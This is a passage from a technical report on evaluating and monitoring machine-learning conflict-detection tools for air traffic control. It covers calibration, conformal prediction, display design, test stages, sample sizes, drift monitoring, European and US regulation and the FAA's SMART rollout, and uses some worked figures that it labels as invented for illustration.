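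A realistic spread does not help if the centre is too far off. With a centre of 2,300 and a standard deviation of 250, the probability is about 0.1 per cent.

### Measuring calibration

To check stated probabilities, a tester groups pairs of aircraft by the probability the tool gave them and counts how many in each group would have lost separation under the clearances in force. These results are invented:

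| Average stated probability | Pairs | Would have lost separation | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 48 | 6% |
| 15% | 200 | 52 | 26% |
| 50% | 100 | 48 | 48% |

The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between stated and actual shares, weighted by the number of pairs. Here it is only 2.9 percentage points, but the gap is 11 points in the middle group, close to the alert threshold, where an error matters most. With 200 pairs, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 5 points.

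Conflicts are rare, so a tester can check a tool's stated confidence more quickly on ordinary climbs. A 95 per cent interval for the climb rate should contain the actual rate in 95 per cent of flights. The overconfident tool's interval runs from about 1,600 to 2,000 feet a minute. If the true standard deviation is 250 feet a minute, that interval contains only 57 per cent of actual rates, and fifty climbs would be enough to expose the fault.

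Calibration has to hold within each traffic group as well as overall. Suppose a tool's 95 per cent intervals contain 97 per cent of outcomes for common aircraft types, which make up nine tenths of the traffic, and 77 per cent for the rest. Overall coverage is 95 per cent, but the intervals for the rarer types are, taken together, far too narrow.

A calibrated tool can still be of little use if it doesn't distinguish between aircraft. Petit and colleagues compared FlowATC with a sampler that ignored each aircraft's past and drew from what other aircraft had done at the same place. The sampler is close to calibrated by construction, but it gives every aircraft at that place the same forecast. On a score that rewards both accuracy and a suitable spread, the largest FlowATC model had 47 per cent less error than the sampler. The smallest had only 25 per cent less, even though its 95 per cent intervals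 were better than the largest model's.

Testers also need to measure calibration at each prediction horizon. Petit and colleagues used their models to predict positions up to six minutes ahead, about three times the horizon used in training. The flow-matching model's density score (lower is better) levelled off at about 20, while the variational autoencoder's rose to about 60. Yet beyond 200 seconds, single samples from the autoencoder were closer to the true positions on average.

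### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a way of correcting a tool's intervals without knowing how its errors are distributed. The usual version works as follows:

1. Developers set aside *n* recorded climbs that they did not use for training.
2. For each climb, they calculate the gap between the predicted and actual climb rates.
3. They sort the gaps and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Call it *q*.
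4. For a new flight, the tool gives its prediction plus or minus *q*.

The interval then contains the actual rate with probability at least 1 − *α*. For 95 per cent coverage and 999 climbs, *q* is the 950th smallest gap. If the overconfident tool's errors really have a standard deviation of 250 feet a minute, *q* is about 490. The interval for B becomes 1,310 to 2,290 feet a minute. This overlaps the dangerous range, so a tool that alerts on any overlap would alert.

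The correction can be large. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), a vision system's boxes fully enclosed only 10.6 per cent of signals. One form of conformal correction raised this to 92.1 per cent, above the 90 per cent target. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that the method also brought the coverage of predicted car positions close to its 95 per cent target.

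The railway figures count only signals that the system had detected. When the system missed a signal, there was no box for conformal prediction to enlarge. Similarly, a wider interval around B's path does not help if a filter has already discarded the pair.

The guarantee is also an average over all flights. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 climbs like B's would lead to a conflict. The intervals contain the actual climb rate in 950 of the 1,000, but 40 of the other 50 could be among the 60 that lead to a conflict. The tool could then miss two thirds of the conflicts and still meet the guarantee.

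The basic guarantee also averages over the possible sets of calibration flights, whereas a centre has only one set and may have been unlucky with it. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) gives a stricter version for a fixed set. To be 1 − *β* confident of the coverage, developers raise the quantile level by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

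where *N* is the number of calibration flights. With 1,000 flights and 95 per cent confidence, the level rises from 95 to 98.9 per cent. With fewer than 600, it would exceed 100 per cent and the formula would give no usable interval. An exact calculation needs only 59 flights, with the largest gap among them as *q*. Even that is demanding for rare types: the British training data contained 61 climbs by the Boeing 787-10, so calibrating on 59 would leave two for training.

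Covering a whole path is harder than covering one moment. A simple method divides the permitted error equally among the time steps. For 60 steps and 95 per cent coverage, the region at each step may miss the aircraft in only one flight in 1,200, so the regions become very wide. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) compares this with a method that calibrates the whole path at once. On fighter jet trajectories, the simple method covered 99.3 per cent of paths, while the whole-path method covered 95.3 per cent with smaller regions. In a conflict probe, unnecessarily large regions cause more false alerts.

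All these results assume that the calibration flights and the new flight are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that predictions over time need an adapted method because successive errors are related. Distribution shift also breaks the assumption. If heavier fuel loads slow every climb by 300 feet a minute, the old *q* is too small until somebody recalibrates it.

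One remedy is to widen the intervals after each miss and narrow them after each success. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Inbound Demand Using Conformal Prediction* applies such a method to about two years of Dutch air traffic data and reports coverage closer to the target than that of a statistical baseline. But it forecasts the number of arrivals, which soon becomes known. An adaptive conflict probe would have to make errors in a new situation before its intervals widened.

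### Uncertainty about the aircraft and unfamiliar situations

A 15 per cent conflict probability can arise in two ways. The tool may have been trained on thousands of climbs like B's, which varied widely for reasons missing from its data, such as the aircraft's mass. Or B may be a new aircraft type, so the tool has little basis for any estimate. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty.

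Developers can partly separate them by training several copies of the model from different random starting points. If copy *j* predicts an average rate *μ*ⱼ with standard deviation *σ*ⱼ, then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\text{mean}(\sigma_j^2)+\text{variance}(\mu_j)$$

The first term measures how much variation among aircraft each copy predicts, and the second measures how much the copies' predictions differ from one another. Suppose five copies predict 1,500, 1,650, 1,800, 1,950 and 2,100 feet a minute, each with a standard deviation of 125. Their combined estimate has an average of 1,800 and a standard deviation of 246, almost the same as in the first example, but about three quarters of the variance now comes from differences between the copies. Their individual conflict probabilities range from almost zero to 64 per cent, with an average of 17 per cent.

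The right response depends on why the estimate is uncertain. If aircraft of B's type vary widely in how they climb, the controller can watch the climb or stop B at FL 340. If the tool's training data included few or no flights of B's type, the controller should check the pair without relying on the tool's estimate. A single percentage would not show which case applies. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) draws a similar distinction in autonomous navigation, using conformal prediction in familiar situations and a safe fallback in unfamiliar ones.

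Disagreement between copies is only a partial warning because all the copies learn from the same recordings and may agree on the same outdated climb rate in LS-10 or expected rescue in LS-1. The inputs still need to be checked directly against the statement of operating conditions (C-21), although this check cannot detect a change in something the tool does not measure.

### Ways of showing confidence under time pressure

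For the constructed encounter, a display could take any of these forms:

| Option | What the controller sees |
|---|---|
| Number | "15%" beside the labels of A and B |
| Colour band | A pale amber tint on both labels, from a scale running from grey to red |
| Widening trajectory | B's likely heights at the crossing, from 35,550 feet up to its cleared level of 39,000 |
| Graded alert | A low-grade alert with a set response, such as "check B's climb rate" |
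| No display and a stricter threshold | Nothing, because 15 per cent is below a threshold of 90 |

A number gives the most detail and lets the controller follow a trend. It also takes time to read and interpret, and may look more precise than it is. If the tool estimates a probability from 50 samples and the true value is 15 per cent, the estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the display could easily show 10 per cent at one update and 20 per cent at the next.

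A colour band is quicker to read, but it doesn't show the controller what to do, and colours already have meanings on the display. A widening trajectory shows where the danger is, and so which remedy might work, but on an ordinary map it shows only horizontal uncertainty. Kandoria, Kim and Samyal (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards*, cite an older model in which uncertainty along the track grows by 0.25 nautical miles a minute, or 1.25 nautical miles by the crossing. The uncertainty that matters here is in B's height, which needs a separate vertical view. Drawing widening trajectories for every aircraft would also clutter the screen.

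A graded alert links each range of probability to an action, which suits a controller who has only a second or two for each aircraft. But the low grades can become a nuisance, as controllers said of the yellow alerts in the FAA's simulation.

Some displays already keep the first signal simple. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool at Maastricht, which puts an orange diamond in the labels of two flights when it predicts a loss of separation within six minutes. The controller can point at the diamond to see the geometry. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a similar division for an automated system, with planned trajectories and clearances on the main display and the reasoning available on request. The system's developers have built prototypes but have not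 yet tested them with controllers.

The last option gives controllers nothing to interpret until a conflict is very likely. Whether this is sensible depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. If a false alert costs *F* and failing to alert for a real conflict costs *M*, alerting is worthwhile when

$$P>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

A threshold of 90 per cent is right only if a false alert is nine times as bad as a missed one, and a threshold of 10 per cent is right only if a missed alert is nine times as bad as a false one. In the constructed encounter, even with its estimate centred on B's true rate of 1,200 feet a minute, the tool with the 90 per cent threshold would alert only if the standard deviation was below about 190 feet a minute.

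### What SafeOPS found

SafeOPS, a European research project, studied how tower controllers might use predictions of go-arounds, in which an aircraft breaks off its landing and climbs away. A go-around can bring the aircraft close to another that has just taken off. For *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information*, Humm and Abate (2022) interviewed nine controllers in four-hour workshops about a display that coloured the aircraft's label and showed a percentage beside its callsign.

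Only two of the nine controllers said they understood what the probability meant. Six said they would prefer a warning above a threshold, typically 90 per cent or higher, to a number. Four thought somebody might read the percentage as part of the callsign. One liked being able to see whether a go-around was becoming more or less likely.

The controllers also said that in most conditions they would hold back the departure whether the forecast was close to 100 per cent or no more than 50 per cent, because safety takes priority over capacity. Displaying the probability gains little if controllers act the same way whether it is high or low. But these were opinions about an early design, and some controllers changed their minds during the discussion. Nobody measured whether seeing a percentage improved or worsened their decisions.

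For *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (2023), Beller, Özer and colleagues ran a simple simulation of Munich airport with five controllers. The display turned an arriving aircraft red when the decision-support tool predicted a go-around, but gave no probability. The researchers scripted both true and false predictions, at 2, 4 and 6 nautical miles from the runway.

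| Case | Result without a prediction | Result with a prediction at 4 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft goes around | Six controller actions; the aircraft come within 1.93 nautical miles with too little vertical spacing | Four controller actions; vertical separation holds throughout |
| The aircraft would have landed | Three controller actions; it lands | Four controller actions; the controller orders an unnecessary go-around |

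Predictions at 2 nautical miles came too late to change anything. At 6 nautical miles, a true prediction preserved separation, but the departing aircraft lost its slot whether the prediction was true or false. False predictions did not cause a loss of separation in any of the scenarios, but SafeOPS's *Impact Evaluation of an Ai-driven Decision Support Tool* lists higher overall and peak workload among their effects. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research results service, describes the possible loss of capacity as negligible compared with the expected gains. The simulation cannot establish that, because it used one traffic situation and fixed aircraft settings.

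The developers followed the controllers' preference for few but reliable warnings. At 4 nautical miles, 87 per cent of the prototype's go-around predictions were correct, but it predicted only 21 per cent of go-arounds. According to CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows*, controllers accepted missed events as long as the predicted ones had 90 per cent confidence.

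This preference does not transfer easily to conflict probes. Controllers already treat every go-around as a surprise, so a missed prediction leaves them about as prepared as they would be without the tool. A centre that relies on a conflict probe for early warning loses that warning when the probe misses a conflict. At a detection rate of 21 per cent, the probe would find about four of the 20 conflicts in the constructed day.

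Abate and Humm (2022), in *Integrated risk framework*, identify the main unwanted effect as controllers taking a forecast for exact information, which could lead to excessive confidence or conflicting clearances. They consider it highly unlikely. But they also recommend high precision so that controllers can treat a prediction as almost certain, which would seem to encourage the same mistake. A conflict probe needs a loss scenario for misreadings in either direction:

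LS-14: The tool gives a sound probability, but the controller misreads it. For example, the planning controller takes 15 per cent to mean that A and B are safe and does not pass the conflict on (CA-11).

### Requirements for the constructed sector

The numerical limits below are placeholders that a centre would replace after its own trials.

C-23: For each main traffic flow, aircraft type and prediction horizon, the tool's 95 per cent intervals for height must contain the actual height in at least 93 per cent of 1,000 test flights. [LS-8, LS-9, LS-13; UA-1, UA-3]

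A tool with true coverage of 95 per cent would almost always pass this test, and one with 92 per cent would fail nearly nine times in ten. If a type has too few flights, the centre can leave it out of the operating conditions or accept wider intervals.

C-24: Among at least 1,000 test pairs with stated conflict probabilities between 5 and 20 per cent, the share that would have lost separation must not exceed the average stated probability by more than 5 percentage points. [LS-13; UA-1]

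C-25: The display must not mark a pair as clear or show a probability that it is clear. [LS-1, LS-2, LS-10; UA-1]

A reviewer can test C-25 by checking every state of the display. C-25 departs from current practice, since Humm and Abate describe the absence of a warning from a conventional tactical tool as assurance that no potential conflict exists. Controllers will still be somewhat reassured when no warning appears, and C-25 only keeps the display from adding to that reassurance.

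C-26: The display must give the warning required by C-22 as a separate sign by the next update, and must not remove an existing alert because of it. [LS-9, LS-11; UA-1, UA-8]

C-27: The tool must draw enough samples to keep the standard error of a conflict probability at or below 2 percentage points at every boundary between alert grades. [LS-4, LS-7; UA-9]

At a boundary of 10 per cent, C-27 requires 225 independent samples.

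The requirement for LS-14 is the easiest to write badly. Humm and Abate's list includes the rule that the meaning of each icon should be immediately apparent or that the icon should have a label. Applied to alert grades, it needs repair:

| Poor requirement | Repaired requirement |
|---|---|
| The meaning of each alert grade must be immediately apparent or labelled. | C-28: In simulated peak traffic, after standard training, controllers must begin the response assigned to an alert grade within ten seconds of its appearance in at least 95 per cent of 200 trials. [LS-14; CA-11] |

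A display that showed a percentage beside the word "risk" would satisfy the poor version of the requirement, even if controllers did not know how to respond to it. The trials for C-28 should include low-grade alerts that turn out to be real conflicts, because controllers are most likely to dismiss these.

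## Setting requirements for testing and performance monitoring

Checking whether a tool meets C-20 or C-24 requires counting its misses. This is difficult because conflicts are rare, and controllers resolve nearly all of them before anyone can see how they would have ended. A centre therefore needs several kinds of test and has to keep measuring once the tool is in service.

### The order of the tests

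The early stages are cheap and put nobody at risk. The later ones are more realistic.

| Stage | What happens | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay | The tool processes recorded surveillance data, clearances and forecasts in their original timing. | Recordings contain few conflicts that ran their course. |
| 2. Generated encounters | Testers build conflicts by shifting recorded tracks in time or by varying climb rates, crossing angles and winds. | Testers choose the mix of encounters, which may differ from real traffic. |
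| 3. Search for failures | A program looks for the encounters that the tool handles worst. | How often such encounters occur |
| 4. Simulation | Controllers work simulated traffic with the tool, including planted misses. | Participants know that they are in a test. |
| 5. Silent running | The tool processes live data beside the current probe, and its advisories go to a log that controllers cannot see. | How controllers would respond to the alerts |
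| 6. Limited use | Controllers in one sector use the tool for a fixed period while the current probe keeps running. | Other sectors, other seasons and heavier traffic |
| 7. Monitoring in service | Analysts compare predictions and alerts with the traffic for as long as the tool is in use. | Faults in situations too rare to show up in the counts |

A replay is realistic only if the tool receives the same data it would have had at the time. Testers must supply the weather forecast issued before each flight instead of the winds measured later. They must also supply each clearance only from the moment the controller entered it. The test days should come after the training days, because a tool in service always works on traffic newer than its training data.

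In stage 2, the overall miss rate depends on which conflicts the testers choose to generate. Suppose a tool misses 0.5 per cent of conflicts between level aircraft and 6 per cent of those that involve a climb. If half the generated conflicts involve a climb, the tool's overall miss rate in the test will be 3.25 per cent. If only a tenth of the sector's real conflicts involve a climb, its miss rate in service will be about 1 per cent. Testers should report the miss rate for each kind of conflict separately, then weight those rates by the sector's own mix of conflicts.

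Alam and colleagues (2009) worked on deliberately searching for failures in medium-term conflict detection. One way to run such a search is to start with random encounters, keep those in which the alert came latest, vary them slightly and repeat. A simple tool might predict B's climb from its average rate over the past two minutes. In the constructed encounter, this tool alerts at once if B has been climbing steadily at 1,200 feet a minute. If B has been climbing at 2,000 and slows to 1,000 one minute from now, the alert comes less than 160 seconds before the loss of separation, which is too late for C-1. A search would soon find worse cases. For example, if B slows to 500 feet a minute after two minutes, the alert comes less than 110 seconds before the loss of separation. Testers have to limit the search to manoeuvres that aircraft really fly, or it will produce many impossible encounters.

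During silent running, controllers cannot see the advisories, so they act as they would without the tool. The centre cannot collect data on this behaviour later, because once controllers can see the alerts, any instruction they give may be a response to one, and the feedback loop in LS-12 begins.

C-29: Every new version of the tool must repeat stages 1, 2, 3 and 5 before controllers use it, and stage 4 if its alerts or display have changed noticeably. [LS-12, LS-13; UA-1, UA-3, UA-5]

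### Scoring an alert after a controller has intervened

Suppose that in the constructed encounter the tool alerts, the tactical controller stops B at FL 340, and B passes 1,000 feet below A. The recording shows that the aircraft stayed separated. It would look much the same if the alert had been false and the controller had stopped B out of caution.

Scoring the tool by whether aircraft actually lost separation can therefore give misleading results. On the constructed day with 20 conflicts, 19 true alerts and 50 false ones, suppose the controllers solve all 20 conflicts. If testers count a conflict only when separation was lost, all 69 alerts look false, and the share of true alerts falls from 28 per cent to zero. The conflict that the tool missed looks like a pair of aircraft it correctly ignored, and the miss rate cannot be calculated because no conflicts are counted. Testers have three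 ways to address this problem, but none is sufficient alone.

To reconstruct the flight, the tester takes the aircraft's state when the intervention took effect and calculates where it would have gone under the old clearance. Suppose the controller had stopped B at FL 310, which it reaches after 1 minute 40 seconds at 1,200 feet a minute. The tester must then estimate the next 2.9 minutes of climb, until the two aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other. From FL 310, any average rate between about 790 and 1,750 feet a minute leads to a loss of separation. If the tester's estimate is a normal distribution centred on 1,200 with a standard deviation of 250, the probability of a conflict is 94 per cent. If it is centred on 1,700 with the same standard deviation, the probability is 57 per cent, and nobody can say whether an alert would have been true. Counting such a pair as 0.57 of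 a conflict is better than rounding it up or down.

The reconstruction model must be independent of the tool. If the tool wrongly predicts a climb of 2,000 feet a minute and the tester reconstructs the climb with the same predictor, the reconstruction also shows B passing safely above A, and the tester counts the absence of an alert as correct. A conventional performance model doesn't repeat the tool's learned errors, but it has its own, so the tester should correct it with the climb rate that radar measured before the intervention.

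A tester can cut each flight wherever a controller changed its clearance and compare predictions with the track only up to the cut. The tester then doesn't have to guess what the aircraft would have done without the change. Hodgkin and colleagues made similar cuts for a different purpose, splitting interrupted climbs into continuous ones so that they could model each separately. They got 36,594 continuous climbs from 30,182 Boeing 737-800 flights.

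This method provides little evidence at longer horizons. If controllers give a climbing aircraft a new instruction every six minutes on average, at random times, about 43 per cent of five-minute predictions remain undisturbed but only 19 per cent of ten-minute ones. As in LS-1, the undisturbed segments also contain too few of the dangerous climbs.

**Comparing with a conventional probe.** Two probes that process the same traffic will disagree about some pairs, and experts can examine those pairs one by one. The overlap also gives an estimate of the conflicts that neither found. Suppose the learned tool finds 190 real conflicts, the conventional probe finds 180, and 175 appear on both lists. If the two probes miss conflicts independently, the estimated total is

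$$\hat N=\frac{190\times180}{175}\approx195.4$$

Together the probes found 195 conflicts, so the estimate suggests that they jointly missed almost none. However, if there were ten more conflicts in which a controller had forgotten to enter a clearance, as in LS-2, both probes would miss all ten and the estimate would not change. The comparison is therefore useful for finding cases for experts to review, but it is weak evidence that no missed conflicts remain.

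The undisturbed segments are the best evidence on prediction error. But judging alerts requires reconstruction, because controllers solved nearly all the conflicts.

C-30: Testers must judge alerts and misses by reconstructing each flight under the clearances in force, using a model that shares neither software nor training data with the tool. They must count uncertain cases by their probability. [LS-1, LS-12; UA-1, UA-3]

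### How many conflicts a test needs

If a tool misses a share *p* of conflicts, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent conflicts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a miss rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent:

$$0.99^{\,n}\le0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx298.1$$

The tool therefore has to detect 299 conflicts in a row. If it misses one, the test needs 473 conflicts, and if it misses two, it needs 628. A sector with 20 conflicts a day produces 299 in 15 days, but a traffic flow with one a week takes nearly six years.

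A tool has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A tool that misses 0.5 per cent of conflicts would detect all 299 test conflicts only 22 per cent of the time, and one that misses 0.1 per cent would do so 74 per cent of the time. A centre that plans to test only 299 conflicts will often reject an acceptable tool or, worse, be tempted to explain away a single miss.

Conflicts on the same day share the same wind and often the same procedures, so each provides less information than an independent one would. If conflicts come in groups of five and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the test needs 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many conflicts, or about 660, which the busy sector produces in 33 days.

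Retraining creates a harder problem, because evidence about one version does not automatically apply to the next. If developers release a version every three months, the flow with one conflict a week provides only about 13 conflicts for testing each version. Detecting all 13 would support only the claim that the miss rate is below 21 per cent.

It is also hard to collect enough conflicts for rare aircraft types. In 60 days of British data, Hodgkin and colleagues had 30,182 flights by the Boeing 737-800 but only 318 by the Beechcraft King Air 200, a small turboprop. If one climb in a hundred would lead to a conflict without intervention, collecting 299 conflicts would take about two months for the 737-800 and about 15 years for the King Air.

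Generated encounters are the only practical way to fill these gaps. They can supply 299 conflicts for any flow in an afternoon, but 299 variations on a single King Air climb are not independent tests. The result also depends on how closely the generated conflicts resemble real ones, which the formula does not account for.

C-31: For each version, main traffic flow and aircraft type, testers must report the highest miss rate compatible with the results at 95 per cent confidence, with real and generated conflicts shown separately. [LS-8, LS-9, LS-13; UA-1]

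Reporting only "no misses" would hide whether a system was tested on 13 conflicts or 299. Under C-31, the miss rate is reported as "below 21 per cent" for 13 conflicts and "below 1 per cent" for 299.

### Monitoring the inputs

Once the tool is in service, changes in its inputs can give the earliest warning, because a monitor can check the inputs before anyone knows where the aircraft went. The simplest checks detect missing reports, impossible values and aircraft not covered by the statement of operating conditions. They will miss unfamiliar combinations of normal values.

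De Vita and colleagues built a monitor for such cases in road traffic. They attached a second network to an already trained trajectory predictor, which they left unchanged, and trained the second network to forecast the later half of each vehicle's observed track from the earlier half. Because both halves have already been observed, the monitor can compare the forecast with the actual movement immediately. The monitor's score is the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to fit what happened.

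On a data set with unfamiliar cities and weather, the score ranked an unfamiliar scene above a familiar one 71.0 per cent of the time, compared with 56.8 per cent for the best earlier method and 50 per cent for guessing. It reached 79.2 per cent for fast vehicles when they were left out of training. The size of the forecasting error, a more obvious score, reached only 51 per cent on the unfamiliar cities and weather. A supplier who offers to monitor a tool by how well it predicts the recent past should therefore have to show that the method works.

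A monitor that ranks an unfamiliar scene above a familiar one only 71 per cent of the time is too weak for warnings about single aircraft. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5 per cent of familiar scenes catches only about 19 per cent of unfamiliar ones. But the same score could work well for traffic as a whole. The curves are 0.78 standard deviations apart, so if every flight became unfamiliar, the average over 100 flights would shift by almost eight standard errors. If only one flight in 20 were affected, an analyst would need about 6,000 flights to see a shift of three standard errors. These figures may not carry over to aircraft, but they suggest using such a monitor to meet the part of C-22 that concerns traffic as a whole.

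### Monitoring prediction error

A second monitor compares each prediction on undisturbed segments with the aircraft's actual position a few minutes later. It can detect the change in LS-10, where an airline starts carrying more fuel and the tool's inputs don't show it.

In that scenario, B's climb rate falls from 1,700 to 1,390 feet a minute, so the climb from FL 290 to FL 350 takes 47 seconds longer than predicted. If the airline operates a third of the flights in the flow, the average error rises by about 16 seconds. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 50 seconds, the average over 25 flights has a standard error of 10 seconds, so a 16-second shift could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

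A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become conspicuous. Let *z* be a group's average error divided by its standard error. After each group *k*, the monitor calculates

$$S_k=\max(0,\;S_{k-1}+z_k-0.5)$$

and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds 5. Subtracting 0.5 each time keeps the sum near zero while the errors are only noise. In this constructed run, the airline changes its fuelling just before group 4:

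| Group of 25 flights | Average error (s) | *z* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 17 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 12 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 21 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 19 | 1.9 | 5.6 (alarm) |

A rule that waited for one group to be three standard errors from its expected value would still not have raised an alarm after group 8. The CUSUM took 125 flights to raise one, which is 30 hours if the flow has 100 flights a day. If the flow has one conflict a week, there is about a one in six chance that a conflict arises in those 30 hours, before anyone knows the predictions are wrong.

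If the groups are independent and normally distributed, this rule also gives a false alarm about once every 940 groups. That is roughly one every eight months for a flow with four groups a day, but a centre that watches 40 such flows will get one every six days. Raising the limit from 5 to 7 cuts the centre's rate to about one every six weeks, but detecting a shift of 15 seconds then takes eight groups on average instead of six. The real false alarm rate will be higher because days of unusual wind affect many groups at once, so the centre should set the limit from its records of silent running.

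### Monitoring alerts, and who must act

Alert counts are easy to collect, and after Guam, a fall in the count deserves as much attention as a rise. On the constructed day, the tool gives 69 alerts. If alerts are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 8, so a count below 44 or above 94 is suspicious. A fault that suppressed alerts for the arrival flow in LS-8 would remove 41 alerts and be noticeable on the first day, but a fault that removed five true alerts would leave 64, well within the normal range.

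STCA alerts are a more sensitive check. If STCA alerts for a pair and the probe gave no earlier warning, the probe may have missed a conflict. Each case is worth examining, although some will have other causes, such as a sudden turn by a military aircraft. If such cases normally occur once in ten days, the probability of two in a given day is about 0.5 per cent.

C-32: Analysts must replay every STCA alert that the probe did not precede, and must use the log required by C-6 to find out why. [UA-1, UA-5]

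A monitor helps only if somebody responds to it. The triggers and time limits below are placeholders for the constructed sector:

| Monitor | Trigger | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, one aircraft | Radar and satellite positions disagree | The tool marks the aircraft, and the two sector controllers check it unaided | Mark at the next update; check on the next scan |
| Inputs, whole feed | Position reports stop for a tenth of aircraft | The technical supervisor tells the operational supervisor, who decides whether to restrict the tool | 2 minutes |
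| STCA without an earlier probe alert | One case | A safety analyst replays it | 1 working day |
| STCA without an earlier probe alert | Two cases in a day | The operational supervisor decides whether to restrict the tool | 15 minutes |
| Prediction error | *S* exceeds 5 in any flow | The analyst on call advises the operational supervisor, who decides whether to restrict the tool there | 1 hour |
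| Number of alerts | Below 44 or above 94 in a day | A safety analyst looks for the flow responsible | Next morning |

The operational supervisor appears so often because the controllers in the sector are busy with traffic and the analysts have no authority over it. This arrangement can fail in its own way:

LS-15: A monitor detects that predictions have become worse, but controllers go on relying on the tool because the alarm reaches an empty office, or reaches somebody who may not restrict the tool. [UA-1, UA-3, UA-5]

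C-33: For every monitor, the centre must name a person on duty at all hours when the tool is in use who can restrict it without further permission, and must test the alarm at least once a month. [LS-15]

What the supervisor switches to, and how, is the subject of the reversion requirements.

### What the rules ask in late 2026

European law already covers changes to air traffic systems, whether or not they involve machine learning. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373, an air traffic service provider must notify its authority of a planned change to its functional system, which includes people, procedures and equipment. The provider must assess the safety of the change and specify how it will monitor whether the changed system keeps meeting its safety criteria. If the authority decides to review the assessment, the provider must wait for approval. A retrained model is a change to the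 equipment, so a centre that plans to retrain every three months should agree with its authority beforehand how it will handle each version.

The equipment itself comes under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1768, which requires an EASA certificate for equipment that helps controllers separate aircraft or prevent collisions. A conflict probe would probably need one.

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning provides a method for the learned part, which these regulations lack. It covers how developers collect and check data, train the model, verify it and explain its output to users. The guidance sorts applications by how much they leave to people. Level 1 applications assist a person, while level 2 applications work with a person as a team. A probe that only reports conflicts belongs in level 1. The formal specifications that EASA proposed in November 2025 would give this approach a stronger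 legal basis. Centres are not bound by them while they remain a proposal, but a supplier who ignores them may have to redo work later.

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to conflict probes, because civil aviation has its own safety law. But the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI components that affect safety. A control centre will therefore meet the Act's requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight mainly through EASA.

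A joint working group of the aviation standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been developing a process standard, ED-324/ARP6983. It concentrates on models that developers train and then freeze before release, which suits a probe with numbered versions. A tool that kept adjusting its weights in service would fall outside this approach, and C-20 could not apply to it because there would be no fixed version to test. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" systems and recommends starting with low-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan for future work and imposes no requirements on a centre.

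None of these documents sets a maximum miss rate for a learned conflict probe. The centre has to choose its own limit, such as the 1 per cent used above, and justify it to the authority.

### The introduction of SMART

The FAA's introduction of SMART, its flow-planning system, shows how a rollout can proceed faster than the system's evaluation. According to the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, SMART is a planning layer used alongside existing systems, and controllers remain responsible for separation.

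Specialists in Washington review the output of the FAA's SMART tool and send recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, according to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026). The command centre forwards them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act.

The FAA began on 21 September 2026 with flights at the three main airports around Washington. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) mentions a further expansion to the en-route centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami. On 10 November the FAA announced the expansion to all 22 en-route centres.

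More than two dozen members of Congress had asked for a pause in a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). They understood that a 90-day evaluation would precede nationwide use. They asked which data the FAA would track, which measures would decide whether the evaluation had succeeded, and who would carry it out. They also wanted to know:

- whether the FAA had completed and signed a safety risk management document;
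- how the models performed in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages;
- what training staff had received;
- whether anyone recorded which recommendations facilities accepted or overrode.

The nationwide expansion came on day 50 of the 90 days from launch, which would have ended on 20 December. Ryan (2026) notes in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again. Ryan reports that they asked for the validation data and the safeguards against outages by 30 November, and raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would answer the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*.

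The second letter also mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA attributes the stop to a telecommunications failure and rules out SMART as a contributor because SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This reason is plausible, and the timing alone is no evidence against it.

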